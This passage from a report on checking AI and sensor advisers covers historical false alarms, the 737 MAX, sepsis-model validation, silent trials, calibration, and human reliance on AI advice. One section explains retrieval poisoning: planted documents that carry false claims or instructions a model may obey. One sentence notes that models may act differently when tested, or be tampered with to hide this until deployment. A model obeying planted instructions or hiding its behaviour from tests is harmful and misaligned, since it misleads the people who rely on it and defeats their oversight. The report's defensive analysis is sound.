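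NORAD's own screens showed nothing, because they received the data by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending out, so when SAC telephoned, its staff could report only that they saw no missiles. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The third reason was available only by luck, because the chip could have put the same false number into every message. The posts would then have agreed, but their agreement would not have been evidence of an attack, since they were all reading the output of the same machine.

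The conference that assessed the threat still didn't close until 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD then installed a program to stop further false messages. The program failed on 6 June, when the same fault sent SAC's crews to their aircraft again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which was a better temporary remedy because it didn't require anyone to understand the fault.

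A digital signature might not have helped. If NORAD had signed each message as it left the building, the signature on the report of 200 missiles would have been valid, because the chip had already changed the number. To address the fault, NORAD added a program that followed each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input. It also gave the filler message its own format and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC changed its orders so that, under most conditions, the duty officer compares NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, which was already available in the room, before alerting the crews.

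Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but they asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. The system was still reporting false events after the repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given about four years after the false warnings.

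### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings, judged them false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana came into line, and high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Forden, Podvig and Postol inferred this from the geometry and call it a guess.

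The five reports may have been one error repeated as sunlight struck different clouds. They came from the same satellite at the same angle, so five alarms gave Petrov hardly more reason to believe in an attack than one did. A program that treated the five as independent would have rated an attack as nearly certain.

Petrov had no good cross-check at the start. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radar showed nothing unusual, but would have picked up missiles only minutes later. The satellites were meant to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, and the radars could not confirm or contradict them during those extra minutes. Petrov relied mainly on the argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, along with doubts about the new satellites. The argument was sensible, but it depended on a belief about American plans and would have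 failed against a small or accidental launch.

The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite, in a different orbit, to watch the same missile fields. Sunlight can't reflect off the same clouds into both satellites at once, so the second view is an independent check on reflections. It is a weaker check on anything that really gives off heat, such as a large fire, because both satellites would detect it. Whether two sources are independent depends on which fault the team is checking for.

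### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a second sensor, but the software that most needed it didn't use it. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings stall. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle was high, and it took its reading from one vane. (MCAS acted on the controls and advised nobody, so these accidents are evidence about data feeds and not about how crews treat advice.)

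In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that in both cases wrong data from one sensor had activated MCAS, a program that pushed the plane's nose down. When the pilots corrected the trim with a switch and released it, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the false reading persisted (FAA, 2020).

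The faulty part on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, leaving a bias that Bellamy (2019) reports as 21 degrees, and nobody at the airline noticed. Investigators could not establish that anyone had performed the installation test properly. The pilots' displays should also have warned them when the two vanes disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. So at least three checks could have caught the error before MCAS used the data: a test at the repair shop, a test at installation, and a comparison between the aircraft's two vanes.

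Boeing's revised software makes that comparison, and MCAS doesn't use the readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This would have caught a 21-degree error in one vane, but it wouldn't catch the same error in both. When two sensors disagree, the comparison alone also can't show which is wrong. That hardly matters for MCAS, since the aircraft can fly without it, but a missile-warning centre can't stop watching whenever its sensors disagree.

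A newer system tries to identify the bad vane by comparing each vane's behavior with what is expected. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors. At takeoff, for example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high angle, and its reading should drop to near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps ice off it. If a reading fails one of these tests, the software blocks it or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see which side has failed. Because the software checks each vane against the physics of flight, it can work even when both vanes fail together.

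Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say the monitors would have caught every sensor failure the search found. This was the company's own test on past failures, and Boeing doesn't report how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy sensor. The FAA certified the 737-10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Starting one year after that approval, newly built 737 MAX aircraft must have the system or an equivalent, and after three years every 737 MAX in operation must have it (Federal Register, 2025). The last aircraft may not have it until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

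### False positions and planted documents

Failures caused by chips or clouds are accidental, but an enemy can choose when a feed fails. An enemy can also create a common-cause failure by finding the one input that several feeds share. When an enemy is interfering, past error rates are a poor guide to whether the next alarm is real.

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites, and a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate those signals. Ships and aircraft then broadcast the false position without their crews knowing. If twenty ships in a harbour all report that they are at an inland airport, their agreement doesn't confirm the position, because one false signal can produce all twenty reports. More plausible false positions are harder to notice.

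Digital signatures help against forged satellite signals, and Europe's Galileo system has offered signed civilian navigation messages as a regular service since 2025. But an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which changes the calculated position. Comparing the position with a source that doesn't use satellites is a stronger defence. Radar can measure a ship's position from outside the ship, and an inertial system on board estimates movement from the ship's own acceleration and rotation. Inertial estimates drift, so a small discrepancy after a long voyage is weak evidence of an attack. Software can also flag a ship that seems to jump ten miles in a second, although an attacker can avoid this check by moving the false position slowly.

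Many language-model advisers share a different input, a store of documents. They search it, copy the passages that best match the question into the model's prompt, and answer from those. An attacker who can add a document to the store can try to get a false passage selected. A very large store gives little protection, because the planted text only has to match one question better than the other passages do. The text may state a false fact or contain instructions that the model treats as coming from its user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a possible cascade in which a poisoned document leads to an action, and an automated agent can complete that sequence before anyone reads the document.

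If an attacker plants the same claim in five differently worded reports, the adviser may present it as well supported, and an analyst may grade it 1 for confirmation. A second AI model that searches the same store will probably find the same five reports, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm the claim.

The most useful protection is to control who can add or change documents and to keep a signed record of each change. New material from outside can go into a separate store until someone has reviewed it, though the adviser will lack the latest reports in the meantime. The adviser should show the passages behind each claim, with their dates, origins and grades, so that an analyst can open them. If a claim would lead to a strike or a change of treatment, the team can require support from a source outside the store, such as a new image or blood test.

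None of this protects against an authorised person who enters something false, or an authentic document that was wrong from the start. A team can at least measure its exposure by having a tester place harmless false records in a copy of the data store and ask the adviser questions that should retrieve them. The test should include the analysts as well as the software, since a false record that the adviser repeats does no harm if an analyst checks the source and rejects the record.

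## How reliable is the adviser itself?

An adviser can be wrong even when its data is sound. To find out how often, a team has to compare the adviser's answers with the truth on many cases. The supplier has usually done this, but on its own cases. A hospital, for example, has different patients, machines and record-keeping, so the supplier's error rate may not apply there. If the hospital measures the adviser's error rate itself, that figure can also go out of date.

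### Testing on known cases

The simplest test uses old cases whose answers the team already knows. For an adviser that identifies what buildings are for, analysts might choose 300 buildings that someone has visited, give the adviser the images and files from before each visit, and count its mistakes. If the files included the visitor's report, the adviser could score well by copying it.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether an adviser's mistakes follow a pattern, whether the same input gets the same answer twice, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, or whether performance collapses on unusual cases. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests asking all four questions as well as measuring accuracy. Repeating the same input matters especially for language models,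 because their output is partly random and a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong an hour later.

Suppose the adviser makes no mistakes on the 300 buildings. An adviser that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the adviser fails once in the 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Even an adviser that made no mistakes on this test could make ten a day if staff used it on 1,000 buildings a day.

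The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Thirty photographs each of ten buildings are not 300 independent trials, because whatever causes an error in one photograph of a building will probably cause one in the next. If only 15 of the 300 buildings were clinics, the upper limit on the failure rate for clinics is 18%, and mistakes about clinics may matter most. These limits also stop applying when conditions change. If the enemy starts hiding launchers in school yards, or the supplier updates the model, the 300 trials no longer represent the cases the team faces.

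### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 past stays at their own hospital. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Clinicians had treated most of the 843 promptly without the model's help. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who did not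 get timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

The researchers also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition from theirs. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened, when an alert has little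 value.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, gives figures that fit this explanation. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. It had apparently learned to detect signs that doctors suspected sepsis more than signs of the disease itself.

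Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and that it had switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also tune the new version on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. The study compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the new version caught 60% of cases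 at each.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. All four health systems had already tuned the model on their own patients, but they still needed to test it locally. A system with a higher AUC can also have a lower share of correct alerts. This is true of MetroHealth compared with Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

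The 60% figure is also too high for Michigan. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there. Counting repeat alerts for the same patient, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

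### Running the adviser unseen

Tests on old cases can miss problems that appear only in daily work. In a silent trial, the adviser runs on live cases, but the decision team doesn't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that started testing an AI for chest X-rays with a silent trial, in which the AI's mistakes could not affect anyone's treatment.

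In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model they built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on old images kept out of training, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial from August to December 2020. The model was labelling every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and shows why a team should never look at sensitivity alone.

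The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Because the researchers had used this trial to find the fix, they tested the retrained model on new patients in a second silent trial, where its AUC was about 0.91. Even so, it correctly cleared only about half of the kidneys without an obstruction.

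A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice, and it measures accuracy only if someone establishes the correct answer for each case. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic. No formal guidelines for these trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

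It is best to run a silent trial before anyone depends on the adviser. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Once an adviser is live, its advice can alter the evidence used to judge it. Their study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion less likely. An alert can also look false because it led to early treatment that prevented the illness.

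### Checking stated confidence

Many advisers state how confident they are in their answers. Recent tests of language models suggest that a team short of time should be cautious about checking only the answers marked as doubtful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models that answer questions by working as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

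Both companies have since released newer models, but a newer or more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which used medical questions, Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration.

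If an adviser's "98%" answers are right 82% of the time on a team's own cases, the team can display 82% instead. This corrects the average, but if nearly every answer gets the same number, it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 scored 79% after an adjustment for guessing, but its stated confidence was not significantly related to whether it was right. A doctor who rechecked only its least confident answers would have done little better at finding errors than one who picked answers at random.

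A team needs to check both that an AI adviser's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average and that its wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than its right ones. The team can sort past answers into groups by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Each group needs many answers, because with only 60, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

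### Drift and updates

An adviser's error rate can change when the cases change, even if the software stays the same. This is called drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the old Epic sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. Within three weeks of the first case, the number of patients had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

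It is unclear whether the model had become less accurate, because the researchers counted alerts but didn't check whether they were correct. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of the alerts may have been justified. Counting alerts takes little effort and quickly shows that something has changed. To learn whether the error rate has changed, someone has to determine the correct answer for a random sample of cases. The sample needs to include cases without an alert, because otherwise it won't show what the adviser missed.

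Such sampling detects large changes faster than small ones. Suppose an adviser's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and the team checks 50 random cases a week. After four weeks, the team would find about eight errors instead of four, but even at the old rate, chance would produce eight or more about one time in 20. After ten weeks, it would find about 20 instead of ten, which chance is unlikely to explain. By then the team would have acted on many wrong answers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so it is hard to say how often they monitor advisers this way.

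Updates at least come at a known time, if the supplier announces them. The team can then run its stored test cases through the old and new versions and examine every case where the answers differ. A new version may be better overall but fail on cases the old one got right, and staff who have learned the old one's weaknesses won't expect those failures. A new data source or format calls for a retest too, as the Toronto model showed. Some of the test cases should be new each time. If a team keeps adjusting an adviser until it passes the same 300 cases, the adviser's score on them no longer predicts how it will do on others.

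Test results may also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until it is in use.

### Forecasts and plans

All these methods require answers that someone can mark right or wrong. A team can check whether the adviser identified a tank correctly, but it can't mark a plan it hasn't carried out yet, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. To judge a plan fairly, the team would have to know how the alternatives would have turned out, but it can carry out only one plan.

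Forecasts are easier to test when there are many of them and they include probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the problems.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect forecaster gets 0. The model got 0.35, while a forecaster who said 10% every time would have got about 0.09. The model's forecasts might score better on problems that someone else had chosen, because a model that picks the problems where it rates its chances highest will tend to pick those where it overrates them most.

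Military advisers seldom make hundreds of forecasts with clear results. Suppose an adviser gives a 70% chance that the enemy will attack tomorrow, the commander reinforces the border, and no attack comes. The forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the attack. When an adviser has no track record, people tend to trust its assessment if it matches their own experience, and Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases.

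Pfaff proposes judging the people and software together by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, help staff form plausible explanations, and improve decisions over time through feedback. These are reasonable aims, but a convincing wrong explanation could meet the first two. Checking the verifiable parts of a plan, such as travel times, fuel needs and whether a bridge is still standing, may be more practical. An error in these is a good reason to reject or rework the plan, although a plan with no such errors may still be poor.

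### Testing before use or during it

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. The law of war requires attackers to anticipate the effects of their methods, which they can't do if nobody has established how a system behaves. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers improve systems by trial and error, but objects to doing this on a battlefield, where the systems are tested on real people. It adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards are in place.

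The main reply is that no test range reproduces a war, so some faults will appear only in use, and carefully monitoring that use also provides evidence. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, supports part of this reply in *Should you Rely on That AI?*, its report on a 2021 workshop about military testing. The report recommends testing throughout a system's life and collecting data in the background from tools already in the field. But it also recommends exercises, wargames and simulation, and more rigorous testing where lives are at risk, so it doesn't support skipping tests before use.

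Field use produces evidence about an adviser's reliability only if someone later finds out what was true. A hospital often learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but an air force may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. Months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not ordered its standard intelligence review. Human Rights Watch therefore has the stronger case about first use, when the error rate is least certain and early mistakes would harm civilians. The reply is stronger for advisers that have already passed realistic tests, because drift makes continued monitoring necessary anyway.

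Militaries could also borrow the silent trial from medicine. An adviser could process live wartime feeds while planners work without seeing its output, and analysts could later compare its identifications with what they had established by other means. The trial would take scarce analysts away from other work and would reveal little about the quality of the adviser's plans. But it would test the adviser on wartime data before its mistakes could kill anyone.

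## Do people notice when the adviser is wrong?

Testing gives a team a rough idea of how many errors to expect from its adviser. How many of those errors lead to bad decisions depends on the people who review the advice. In experiments, reviewers miss many errors and also reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Two rates and a hundred cases

To measure how well someone reviews advice, a team needs both the share of wrong advice the person rejects and the share of right advice they accept. Either figure alone means little, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

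Suppose an adviser answers 100 cases and gets 90 right. A reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. If every rejected right answer becomes an error, the reviewer keeps 85.5 right answers and adds 3 corrections, for a total of 88.5, which is fewer than the adviser gets right alone. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 45% of the wrong answers or reject only about 3% of the right ones.

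The same reviewer would be useful with a weaker adviser:

| Right answers from the adviser alone, per 100 | Right answers after review |
|---|---|
| 60 | 69 |
| 80 | 82 |
| 90 | 88.5 |
| 99 | 94.4 |

With these rates, review helps only if the adviser is right less than about 86% of the time. If a team switches to a more accurate adviser, its old checking routine could therefore make its decisions worse.

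This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the adviser proposes targets, accepting a wrong one may kill civilians, while rejecting a valid one may leave an enemy truck intact. A team that considers the first error ten times worse would give up 4.5 valid targets to stop 3 wrong strikes, even though this lowers its accuracy.

A reviewer can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but will then reject more correct advice too. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose scoring checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their tendency to reject advice. Most existing tests ask people to rate themselves instead of measuring their performance. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales of "AI literacy", only three of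 which were based on performance.

### Following wrong advice

The best-known figures on wrong advice come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

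That experiment used a simulated AI, which was wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. Later studies have used real models, other tasks and larger groups. Some report much lower rates of harm, but they often use a different denominator to calculate them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7%, someone who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, someone who had been wrong alone ended up right after seeing a right prediction. The AI still helped on average, cutting the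 typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong predictions that people followed must be higher. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later and nobody repeated the task without AI.

Participants had a 10-second countdown for half the images. Harmful changes were equally common with and without it (19 of 280 estimates each), but the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. That difference could be chance, since each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

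The evidence that people leaned on the AI more under time pressure is firmer. Psychologists measure this with the "weight of advice", which is the distance someone moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. If someone first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. People gave less weight to poor predictions than to good ones but could not ignore them. (A countdown is also a crude substitute for a heavy caseload, which is where time pressure in pathology usually comes from.)

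*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested how errors planted in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other group's were error-free. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

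These averages cover all six cases. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap between them averaged about 28 points on the three with planted errors. Some of that gap reflects the help that good advice gave the other doctors. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it doesn't show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done alone.

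Pathologists rarely adopted wrong advice in a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. These low rates are weak evidence that pathologists notice wrong advice, because an accurate model makes few errors, and harm would be rare even if pathologists followed most of them.

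In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists in actual consultations were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely in these consultations, but the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

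Some of this deference isn't specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was attributed to an AI. The same paper cites evidence that wrong computer prompts led people reading medical images to miss cancers they had found unaided.

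### Rejecting right advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner before shooting it down in 1988. Under-reliance like this gets less attention than automation bias, but in some experiments it causes more errors.

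In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language-model system, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. CORA's errors were real mistakes, not ones planted for the study. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

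In 171 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these (64%). In another 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept their own answer in 31 (65%). The rates are similar, but the first situation was far more common, so the doctors missed 61 correct answers by rejecting CORA's advice and gave up 17 correct answers of their own when CORA was wrong.

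By these counts, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying its every answer. They would also have given up 48 correct answers of their own. A doctor who always knew whether to believe CORA or their own answer would have been right 94% of the time.

An earlier trial supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with access scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The difference was not statistically significant, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access may have rejected its advice, and others may have asked it poor questions and so never received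 the good answers.

Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that there is little evidence for the common worry that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), he and two colleagues built a replica of a targeting system and tested it in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

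That challenges the usual assumption, but the experiments measured how often people approved strikes, not how accurate their decisions were. Approving fewer AI-recommended strikes is under-reliance only if those recommendations were as sound as the human ones. Participants also had no commander pressing them for a thousand targets, as US planners reportedly did before the Iran war.

Kahn and colleagues could measure accuracy because their task had a right answer. They took the task from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling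 the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

For the follow-up, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task in 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, and whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

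A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the comparison group was worse at the task and so had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right, so the description of the adviser's testing had no bearing on its accuracy. It was sensible of the cadets to trust a tested adviser more, but they would have done so even if the description was false.

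### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer can write down an answer before seeing the advice, then look for further evidence if the two differ. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that use other software, cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. This also gives an organisation the first answers it needs to calculate both rates.

Deciding before seeing the adviser's answer can't help reviewers catch an error they share with the adviser. In 44 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, both the doctor and the adviser were wrong at the start. Deciding first also doesn't stop people from abandoning a right answer, as some doctors in that study did even though all of them had decided first.

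Requiring a first answer from the reviewer takes a lot of time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task unaided before the adviser can help. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors without GPT-4 spent an average of 565 seconds on each case. A team that requires a first answer of that quality spends more than nine minutes on each case, however fast the adviser is.

People who form an answer before seeing advice tend to stick to it, which protects them from wrong advice but may also keep them from using good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, tested the AI as a first opinion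 and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either than with conventional resources.

A reasonable compromise is to require reviewers to answer before seeing the advice when a mistake would be hard to undo, and in a random sample of other cases. The sample would show whether reviewers are following too much advice or too little, without doubling the work on every case.

### Showing sources and uncertainty

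Sources seem an obvious remedy, since a reviewer can check whether they support the answer. Chanda and colleagues asked their doctors to make this check before giving a final answer.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

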